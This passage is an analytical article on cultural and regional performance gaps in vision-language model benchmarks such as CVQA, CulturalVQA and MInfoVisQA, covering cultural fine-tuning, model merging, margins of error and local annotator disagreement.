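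Missing local data therefore seems to explain part of LLaVA's failure to recognise African subjects. How much it explains is uncertain, because the continents supplied different amounts of data and the African training set again included the concepts in the African test.

CVQA is a fairer test of CultureVLM because residents wrote its questions. The smaller LLaVA improved on CVQA by 7% on average, with gains for most countries. Practice with multiple-choice questions could also account for some of this improvement. The training did little harm on other benchmarks. Scores for three of the models changed by less than one point on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and TextVQA, which tests reading text in images.

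### A small gain from millions of facts

The Carnegie Mellon team trained Pangea-7B, an existing multilingual model, on 13 million open-ended and five million multiple-choice questions from CulturalGround. They mixed in 5.8 million general examples so it wouldn't lose other skills. They left the part of the model that processes images unchanged, so any improvement must come from new facts or better links between image features and words. The table compares Pangea-7B with the resulting model, CulturalPangea.

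| Test | Pangea-7B | CulturalPangea |
|---|---|---|
| CVQA | 56.9% | 59.1% |
| MaRVL | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| ALM-Bench (cultural questions in many languages) | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| MERLIN (naming subjects of news stories) | 66.0% | 81.1% |
| MaXM | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| M3Exam (exam questions) | 42.0% | 46.7% |

Scores on CVQA rose by only 2.2 points, or by 1.6 according to the more detailed results, which put Pangea's average at 57.5%. Llama-3.2-11B scored 69.6% in the same comparison without any of this training. The choice of starting model evidently affected CVQA scores more than training on millions of questions about Wikidata entries did.

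The 15-point gain on MERLIN comes partly from training on the same task. MERLIN uses news articles and pictures in five languages and expects the exact Wikipedia title of the subject. The training mix included about 90,000 examples from BBC articles, in the same five languages and English, that also asked for exact Wikipedia titles. When the team also accepted other names and longer answers, the score rose by about eight points instead, from 80.8% to 88.4%.

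The team removed 4,575 training examples that overlapped with MERLIN. A similar check would be useful for CVQA, because both CVQA and CulturalGround include images from Wikimedia Commons. If the same photograph is in both, CulturalPangea could have learned its subject's name in training.

The results for individual country-language pairs don't show the weakest ones catching up. Some of the changes on CVQA were:

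| Country-language pair | Pangea-7B | CulturalPangea |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore-Chinese | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| China-Chinese | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| India-Urdu | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| Mexico-Spanish | 61.9% | 56.3% |
| Ethiopia-Amharic | 35.9% | 39.7% |
| Sri Lanka-Sinhala | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Nigeria-Igbo | 46.5% | 43.5% |

Chance could explain many of these changes. The lack of improvement in Sinhala on CVQA is still surprising, because CulturalPangea gained about 14 points in Sinhala on ALM-Bench. Whether the new data appears to help therefore depends on the test. One possible reason is that the data covers some subjects better than others. On ALM-Bench, CulturalPangea's heritage score rose from 64% to 72%, while its festivals score hardly changed. Wikidata has many entries for old buildings but is a poor source for what people do at a festival.

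CulturalPangea also improved by an average of 3.3 points in 17 ALM-Bench languages that were not in its training data, including 11 points in Scots Gaelic. However, the training data still covers countries where some of these languages are spoken. Assamese, Gujarati and Bhojpuri, for example, are spoken in India, which the data covers in other languages. The improvement could come from facts about India that the model learned in Hindi, or from a general improvement in answering questions.

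Results on the general tests were also mixed. Nearly half of the average gain on M3Exam came from Vietnamese, where the score rose from 19.8% to 33.6%. The first score is below chance, so Pangea had probably been answering in the wrong format. The English score on M3Exam fell from 61.4% to 58.0%, so the claim that the training doesn't reduce general ability is not true of every test.

### Merging a regional model with the original

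Cahyawijaya and colleagues published a regional version of Gemma-3 (27B) in April 2026. They trained it on pictures from South-East Asia, including some from CulturalGround, and on general instructions that they had translated into the region's languages. A scoring model removed low-quality examples. To keep the original model's skills, they then merged the two models by averaging each of their parameters:

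merged parameter = β × regional parameter + (1 − β) × original parameter

With β at 10%, the merged model, SEA-Gemma-3, is still mostly the original. The table shows what happened as the regional share increased.

| Regional share (β) | CVQA, all | CVQA, South-East Asia | SEA-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original) | 67.2% | 67.8% | 41.0% |
| 10% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 61.7% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 59.5% |
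| 100% (no merging) | 35.6% | 36.2% | 41.9% |

Without merging, regional training nearly halved the CVQA score, even on South-East Asian questions. The model probably kept its knowledge of the region but became bad at choosing among options. When people ranked the models' answers for South-East Asia, they rated the unmerged model about as highly as the merged one (2.23 against 2.22, where higher is better) and above the original (2.09). For the rest of the world, they ranked the unmerged model far below the original (1.18 against 2.54).

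The 10% merge raised the CVQA score by 1.7 points on South-East Asian questions and by 1.6 points overall. If new regional knowledge were the main reason, the South-East Asian gain should be clearly larger than the overall gain. The original Gemma-3 also had no regional gap to close on CVQA, since it already scored slightly higher on South-East Asian questions than on the whole test.

The SEA-VQA score rose by almost 21 points, but some of that gain could come from fixing the answer format that probably gave the original Gemma-3 its 0% on Laos. Cahyawijaya and colleagues also chose β using scores on the evaluation tests, which would normally favour the merged model, but this made little difference here because the 5% and 10% merges scored almost the same.

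### Training without any cultural material

ANCHOR, a training method that Du and colleagues published in August 2026, is a useful comparison because it adds no cultural facts. Its 135,000 training examples are English questions and answers about COCO and GQA pictures, translated into nine languages. If CVQA scores rise after this training, the model must be making better use of what it had already learned.

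Du and colleagues designed ANCHOR to fix the delay in interpreting images that they had found in LLaVA-1.5. They train only the first ten layers and the part that connects them to the image processor. At layer 10, they compare the model's representation of each patch of the picture with the one produced by SigLIP, a separate image model, and reward similarity:

training loss = usual loss on the answers − 0.4 × average similarity to SigLIP

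The two comparison methods use the same examples without SigLIP. Standard training uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. "Early layers only" retrains the same layers as ANCHOR. The table gives CVQA scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with local-language prompts.

| Country-language pair | Original | Standard training | Early layers only | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
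| Spain-Spanish | 67.0% | 62.0% | 50.3% | 69.3% |
| Egypt-Egyptian Arabic | 32.5% | 31.5% | 29.6% | 37.3% |
| China-Chinese | 48.6% | 44.7% | 42.8% | 49.1% |
| Mongolia-Mongolian | 29.8% | 31.1% | 32.1% | 33.2% |
| Ethiopia-Amharic | 26.5% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 26.4% |
| Romania-Romanian | 51.0% | 46.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% |
| Average of all 39 pairs | 41.6% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

Retraining the early layers without SigLIP lowered the model's score on the Spanish questions by almost 17 points, although Spanish was one of the training languages. With SigLIP, the score rose by two points. ANCHOR's main achievement is therefore to prevent the damage that this kind of training otherwise does, since its average gain over the original model is only 0.4 points.

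Within that average, the 14 pairs whose languages were in the training data gained a mean of 1.8 points, while the other 25 lost 0.4. That loss is entirely due to Romania, where the score fell by almost 14 points. On the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the Romanian score rose by one point, so the drop may be an accident of one training run. Amharic scores stayed close to chance throughout, and earlier access to the picture won't help much if the model can't read the question.

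Du and colleagues also report gains over standard training of 1.6 to 2.5 points on CVQA for two newer models, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3. Standard training lowered LLaVA-1.5's average by 1.6 points, so the newer models may have ended up little better than they were before training.

Training a model on ordinary pictures with no cultural content can raise or lower its score on a cultural test by several points. A two-point gain after cultural training, like CulturalPangea's on CVQA, is therefore too small to attribute to the cultural content without a control trained on ordinary pictures.

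### Editing one concept at a time

Knowledge editing is meant to correct a single mistake without retraining the model on millions of examples. It changes a few parameters, or adds an external memory, so that the model gives a new answer to one question and otherwise stays the same. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos et al., October 2026) tests whether this works for cultural concepts.

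The CulturalBind dataset has 3,216 photographs of 1,090 concepts, mostly from CulturalGround. Before editing anything, the researchers tested how well models could already answer questions about a concept from its name or its picture. For example, one question asks in which region people commonly play the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, at weddings. The other version replaces the name with a photograph and the words "this wind instrument". The table also shows how well the models could name the concept from a photograph. Another model graded all the answers, and scores are out of 100.

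| Model | Fact, with the name | Fact, with the picture | Naming the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 52.2 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 47.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 (38B) | 38.9 | 20.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | 32.4 | 23.9 | 34.6 |

This comparison is cleaner than the one in BLEnD-Vis because the pictures are photographs and the fact stays the same in both versions. The models often had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Increasing model size helped much more with text than with images. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 15 points higher than the 4-billion one on facts when the question gave the concept's name, but less than two points higher on naming the concept from an image.

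GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, at more than 27 points, but how Nikandrou and colleagues selected questions may have widened it. They removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the image, which took away its lucky guesses but not necessarily those of other models. The concepts also come from sources with plenty of text about them. If nobody has described a custom online, a model may lack the facts about it as well as the ability to recognise it.

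For the editing experiments, they chose concepts that a model had failed to recognise and taught it the right name from one photograph. They then tested whether the edit carried over in several ways:

- **Generality:** The model should give the name when the question has different wording or the photograph shows another nadaswaram.
- **Locality:** Its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.
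- **Portability from picture to fact:** It should be able to answer the question about weddings from the photograph.
- **Portability from picture to description:** It should be able to say what a nadaswaram looks like when there is no photograph.

Existing editing methods reliably corrected individual mistakes, but all had low portability. A model could learn to say "nadaswaram" when shown the instrument and still be unable to use what it had learned about nadaswarams from text, because the edit hadn't connected the label to the rest of the model's knowledge. Performance also deteriorated quickly when the researchers made one edit after another, which anyone filling gaps for a whole country would have to do.

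## How much of a regional gap belongs to the model

Training on local material can close only the part of a regional gap that comes from missing local knowledge. A model may also score lower on Rwanda than on Canada by chance, or because the Rwandan questions are harder, Rwandans disagree about the answers, or the model reads the language or script badly. The published results are often detailed enough to test these explanations.

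### Chance

The questions about a country are a sample of all the questions its annotators could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Every country-language pair in CVQA has at least 200 questions. For a score of 50% on 200 questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200), or 6.9 points. When we compare two countries, both scores are uncertain:

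margin of the difference = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

For two sets of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is at most about 9.8 points. LLaVA's 21-point gap between Brazil and Mongolia in English is about twice that, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A five-point gap between two CVQA countries could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but CVQA has about two questions per photograph, and questions about the same photograph are not independent. If a model always got the questions about a photograph either all right or all wrong, 200 questions would provide only as much information as 100, and the margin of error would be almost ten points instead of seven.

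The choice of countries to compare also matters. If a model's true accuracy were 50% for all 39 country-language pairs, with 200 questions in each, the highest and lowest scores would still be about 15 points apart on average. Gemma-3's scores on CVQA range from 43% or lower to at least 81%, a much wider gap, but the lowest-scoring country may be last partly by chance.

CulturalVQA has fewer questions for some countries than for others, and probably only 39 for Germany. We can infer a likely number for the other countries from their scores, as we did for Germany. The table shows GPT-4o's margins in the 2024 test by Awal and colleagues.

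| Country | Questions (inferred) | GPT-4o | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 39 | 61.5% | ±15 points |
| Ethiopia | 94 | 56.4% | ±10 points |
| Rwanda | 181 | 46.4% | ±7 points |
| Canada | 200 | 72.0% | ±6 points |
| United States | 325 | 66.8% | ±5 points |
| Nigeria | 342 | 43.3% | ±5 points |

GPT-4o scored five points higher on Germany than on Ethiopia, but the margin of error for that difference is 18 points. Averaging across several countries gives a more reliable result. The gap between North America and the three countries in sub-Saharan Africa is 21 points, with a margin of error of about six, so chance can't explain most of it.

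NormViz, by Yerukola and colleagues, has a similar imbalance, with 410 image pairs for Vietnam and 92 for the United States. For a model that gets 20% of the pairs right, the margin of error is about four percentage points for Vietnam and eight for the United States.

These margins only cover chance variation in which questions the same annotators wrote. Different annotators may find different things interesting or write harder distractors, and the margins don't include that variation.

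### Harder questions and local disagreement

If people from a country can't agree on the answer to a question, a model's wrong answer is weak evidence of what it knows. Awal and colleagues calculated a human agreement score by having GPT-4 grade each annotator's answer against the other annotators' answers to the same question. The average score was above 80% in Iran but much lower in Rwanda and Nigeria.

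| Country | GPT-4o | Human agreement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 46.4% | 56.1% | 9.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.3% | 61.8% | 18.5 points |

GPT-4o's scores for Rwanda and Nigeria are only three points apart, but it scores about 10 points below local people for Rwanda and about 18 below for Nigeria. A ranking by raw score would not show this difference.

The comparison is rough because the two columns don't cover the same questions. Awal and colleagues calculated human agreement only for the 1,455 questions with at least three answers. The model scores cover more questions, about 2,080 based on the set sizes inferred from those scores. The number of answers depended on which annotators were available, and nobody has checked whether questions with three or more answers are easier than the others.

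The grading also favours the model when people disagree. When asked where in Rwanda farmers mostly grow the crops in a picture, the three annotators each named a different district, and a model could get credit for naming any of the three. A model's score can therefore exceed human agreement, and GPT-4o's true shortfall for Rwanda may be larger than 10 points.

The nine-point difference between the shortfalls could also be due to chance, since the margin of error from the two model scores alone is about nine points. The example shows how much a human reference can change a comparison, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o does worse on Nigeria than on Rwanda.

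We can apply the same correction to the 21-point gap between North America and sub-Saharan Africa. Awal and colleagues report shortfalls of less than seven points for Canada and the United States and more than 13 for Ethiopia, apparently for GPT-4o. The average shortfall is then at least 14 points for the three African countries and at most seven for North America. The corrected gap is therefore at least seven points, and it could be as large as 19 because human agreement is no higher than about 85% in any country.

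Local disagreement could therefore account for anywhere from a small part to about two-thirds of GPT-4o's regional gap. A rerun that scored people and models on the same questions, against the same number of reference answers, would narrow this range considerably.

Across the 11 countries, human agreement correlated at 0.75 with GPT-4o's scores and 0.69 with Gemini's, but only at 0.1 to 0.4 with the open models' scores. The commercial models may have known enough for the clarity of the questions to matter, while the open models lacked so much knowledge that clarity made less difference. This would fit the earlier finding that InternVL-1.5's gap was nearly twice as large as GPT-4o's on the same questions. But with only 11 countries, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

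Awal and colleagues also checked whether differences in question difficulty could explain the gap. They measured difficulty by the average length of a country's questions, assuming that longer questions require more nuanced knowledge. The correlation between length and accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.3 for most models, but it averaged −0.52 for GPT-4o and Gemini, which tended to do worse on countries with longer questions. Awal and colleagues discount this result because question length varies little between most of the countries.

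A question's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. "What is the art above called?" is short, but a person who has never seen a rangoli can't answer it. The question about the instrument for preparing Ethiopian coffee is much longer, and the extra words make it easier.

The other check was whether countries with more reference answers per question get higher scores, since GPT-4 grades more leniently when it has more acceptable answers to compare with. The correlation was between −0.3 and 0, so there was no sign of this effect. But with only 11 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so neither check could have detected a moderate effect.

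### Large gaps without cultural questions

A model can also show a very large regional gap on questions unrelated to local customs. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from civil service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. The questions cover 17 subjects, including mathematics, physics and law. The model receives a scan of the whole question, including the answer options, and the only text in the prompt is an instruction on how to format the answer.

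The table shows four of the 28 models. Random guessing scores 20% to 25%.

| Model | Taiwan | Japan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.5% | 87.6% | 8 points |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 87.5% | 7 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 96.1% | 31.3% | 65 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 7.1% | 66 points |

Another table in the paper gives Gemini-3-Pro slightly different scores, 97.5% and 29.6%, but the gap is similar. The margins of error are about two points, far too small for chance to explain the gap.

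Kim and colleagues attribute the low Japanese scores mainly to the script and the layout. Japanese exams can have vertical text, a mix of two kinds of script, and small pronunciation guides beside the characters. These features probably make the pages harder to read, but Gemini-2.5-Pro got 88% right on the same pages. Gemini-3-Pro is a newer model from the same company, and it is hard to believe that its physics or law is so much weaker when the exam is Japanese.

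Answer formatting is a more likely explanation. A reply counts as wrong unless it ends with a sentence in exactly the required format, and replies have a length limit. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 7%, far below what guessing would score, as we would expect if many of its replies contained no valid answer. Of ten failures that Kim and colleagues examined from various models and regions, four had no valid answer. They don't report how often this happened in Japanese, so we can't tell how much of Gemini-3-Pro's gap it explains.

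In one study that tested models on scanned exams from different regions, the variance in a model's scores was 2.5 times as large between regions as between subjects. The researchers acknowledge that the exams differ in difficulty and subject mix, and that firm causal claims would need controlled experiments. They propose, for example, giving the model the text of the question along with the scan. If Gemini-3-Pro's Japanese score then rose to 90%, the model must have had trouble reading the page.

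*MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled design. It took 87 charts and 41 tables from existing datasets, translated their labels and questions into 24 languages, and redrew each image from the same numbers, so every language has the same 128 questions. If each language had its own 128 questions, chance alone would typically put about 14 points between the best and worst of 24 scores near 80%. Using the same questions for every language removes much of that noise.

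Gemini-3.8-Flash and Kimi-K3 had the same average, 80.4%. Gemini's scores ranged from 76.6% to 84.4%, a gap of 7.8 points, and Kimi's ranged from 64.1% to 84.4%, a gap of 20.3 points. Almost all of the difference between the two gaps comes from Telugu, a language of southern India. Kimi got 82 of the 128 Telugu questions right, and Gemini got 99 right. Without Telugu, Kimi's gap would be 8.6 points.

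Telugu was the lowest-scoring language for most of the 25 models, possibly because poor translation made the questions harder. Both reviewers were native Chinese speakers who relied on translation tools for most of the other languages. An automatic check flagged 82% of the language versions for review, and the reviewers eventually accepted every one. But Gemini answered 77% of the Telugu questions correctly, so most of them are answerable, and Kimi's weakness in Telugu is probably real.

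Jiang and colleagues also kept the question in English and changed only the language of the chart. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing how people live in India or Japan, but all 25 models still did worse on average with charts in the other 23 languages than with English ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 86.7% to 82.5%, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell by 13 points.

CVQA's questions come as text, so the model doesn't have to read a scanned page, but it still has to read the language and produce an answer that the scoring program accepts. Comparing scores on English and local-language prompts gives a rough measure of the language effect. The difference is small for the strongest commercial models, but the small open models that Tonja and colleagues tested did much worse in African languages than in English.

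### One country, several groups

Some local disagreement comes from treating a country as a single culture. A question from Nigeria asks for the local name of the item people are beating in a picture. The annotators answered "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums". Awal and colleagues explain that the Yoruba use the Ìlù and the Igbo use the Igba. A Yoruba and an Igbo annotator can therefore give different answers that are each right for their own community, and the difference still lowers Nigeria's agreement score.

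Awal and colleagues suggest that the same problem lowers agreement in Rwanda, but their example, the question about where the crops grow, doesn't support this well. People who name three different districts seem to disagree about a fact, or to know their own district best, rather than to belong to different subcultures.

A single national score can also hide differences in how well a model does for groups within a country. Gemma-3 (27B), for example, scored about 13 points higher on Tonja and colleagues' Hausa questions than on their Igbo ones. The margin of error on that difference is about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although the choice of question writers still might.

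The opposite mistake is to let one group represent a whole country. In CVQA, France's score depends entirely on questions from Breton speakers. In NormViz, a majority vote of three annotators decides what counts as proper. If 10% of a country's people hold a different view and the annotators are a random sample, that view will win only about 3% of the time. A model that has learned the minority's norm will usually lose points for applying it.

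People who live outside their country of origin don't fit well into these datasets. Tonja and colleagues hired only residents of the country, and Awal and colleagues accepted only natives and long-term residents. Under these rules, a woman who grew up in a Turkish family in Berlin could write questions for Germany, but probably not for Turkey. Neither country's score would measure how well a model answers questions about her family's customs. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that equating cultures with national borders can overlook minority and diaspora communities.

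Finer groups would help, but keeping the margin at seven points for each of three Nigerian groups would require about 600 questions instead of 200, and more than one writer per group. Researchers would also have to decide how to define the groups, since age, religion or city might divide people more sharply than language does.

### Test questions that models may have seen

Newer models may have been trained on CVQA, because Romero and colleagues published it with its answers in June 2024. Such a model could reproduce a memorised answer, such as "The Liffey", without recognising anything in the photograph.

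Leakage can shrink or widen a regional gap. A model that had memorised all of CVQA would score close to 100% for every country, and the gaps would disappear. If only some of the material leaked, scores would rise for the countries it came from. CulturalVQA's images come from English-language web pages that predate the benchmark, so models may have seen some of them with their original captions.

MInfoVisQA shows how training-data leakage could create a gap between languages. Its charts and tables come from six public datasets, mostly in English, whereas the translated versions are new. A model trained on the originals might do better in English for that reason alone. GPT-6 Astra did do best in English, but we would also expect that if it simply reads English best.

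The published CVQA scores show no obvious sign of large-scale memorisation. GPT-5 scored about the same in 2025 as GPT-4o had in 2024, and Gemma-3 still had a 30-point gap between Brazil and Mongolia. A model that had memorised most of the answers would have done much better. This evidence is indirect and doesn't cover models released since.

A better test would be for annotators from the original country-language pairs to write another 200 questions under the same guidelines and keep them private. If a model scored 85% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones, and people found both sets equally hard, the model had probably seen the public ones. A cheaper check is to repeat Romero and colleagues' comparison of personal and web photographs with current models. This could show that a model had seen the web images before, but not that it had memorised the whole dataset.

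### Gaps that recur across different tests

A country's low score on one test may be due to the quirks of that test, among other causes. Quirks become a less likely explanation if the country also does badly on tests with different writers, languages and formats. The table compares scores for Ethiopia and Brazil with the average across all countries or languages in two locally written tests. CulturalVQA asks open-ended questions in English, and the CVQA scores appear to be for multiple-choice questions in the local language.

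| Test and model | Average | Ethiopia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA, GPT-4o | 61.4% | 56.4% | 76.4% |
| CulturalVQA, InternVL-1.5 | 46.2% | 26.6% | 52.5% |
| CVQA, Gemma-3 (27B) | 65.7% | 62.8% | 80.6% |
| CVQA, Qwen3-VL (32B) | 58.8% | 42.7% | 76.1% |

Ethiopia is below average in all four rows. GPT-4o and Gemma-3 score three to five points below their averages, which is within the margin of error, while InternVL-1.5 and Qwen3-VL score 16 to 20 points below theirs. The models answered the same questions, so a difference this large must come from the models themselves. Weak Amharic probably explains much of Qwen3-VL's gap. InternVL-1.5 answered in English, so a lack of knowledge about Ethiopia is a more likely cause.

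BLEnD-Vis supports the same conclusion. The 12 models it tested scored an average of five points lower on Ethiopia than across all regions when the question came with a picture, and 14 points lower when the question gave a name instead. Its pictures are machine-generated and its questions are based on facts about everyday life, so it shares few of the other two tests' weaknesses.

Brazil scores well above average in both locally written tests, so a division between the West and everywhere else doesn't describe the results well. Results on NormViz are similar across a range of models, from GPT-4o to the newer Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Yerukola and colleagues found the lowest group accuracy in sub-Saharan Africa, southern Asia and South-East Asia, and comparatively high accuracy in western Europe and South America, particularly Argentina and Brazil.

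Other gaps don't recur across benchmarks. Open models score low on CVQA's Japanese questions, but no other photograph test discussed here confirms that they know little about Japan, and EuraGovExam's Japanese results probably have a different cause. ValueGround's questions are about survey opinions, so its low scores for Mexico can't confirm or contradict a result about food or festivals.

The evidence is therefore strongest for a real weakness on parts of sub-Saharan Africa, though its size depends heavily on the model. In 2024, weaker open models scored 40 points lower on sub-Saharan Africa than on North America, with no language barrier involved. GPT-4o's gap between the same regions was 21 points, of which at least seven remained after the correction for local disagreement.

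The size of the gap in the newest models is unknown. GPT-6 Astra has a published gap of 9.4 points between its best and worst languages on MInfoVisQA, but that benchmark uses charts with translated labels, which don't test cultural knowledge. No one appears to have published its scores by country on a photograph test with locally written questions. The best commercial models lose little when the language changes, which suggests that language will explain less of their gaps than it did for LLaVA, but this doesn't measure how much local knowledge they still lack.

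### Reporting a gap

The corrections in this section suggest a better measure than the difference between two raw scores. Researchers could first calculate how far a model falls short of local people on the same questions:

shortfall = human agreement score − model's score

The gap between two countries is then the difference between their shortfalls. Its margin of error should include uncertainty in both the human and model scores. The same grader should score people and models, using the same number of reference answers for both.

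For Nigeria, a report on GPT-4o would give its score of 43%, with an interval of 38% to 49%, next to a human agreement score of 62%. It would also give the number of questions and writers and the share of replies without a valid answer. Readers could then see whether a low score might come from a small sample, disputed questions or a formatting problem.

Researchers should also report the lowest group score, because an average can be high even when one group does badly. Kimi-K3 averages 80.4% on MInfoVisQA but scores 64.1% in Telugu, so the average is of little use to a Telugu speaker. The lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck, so researchers should retest that group with new questions before concluding that the model serves it worst.
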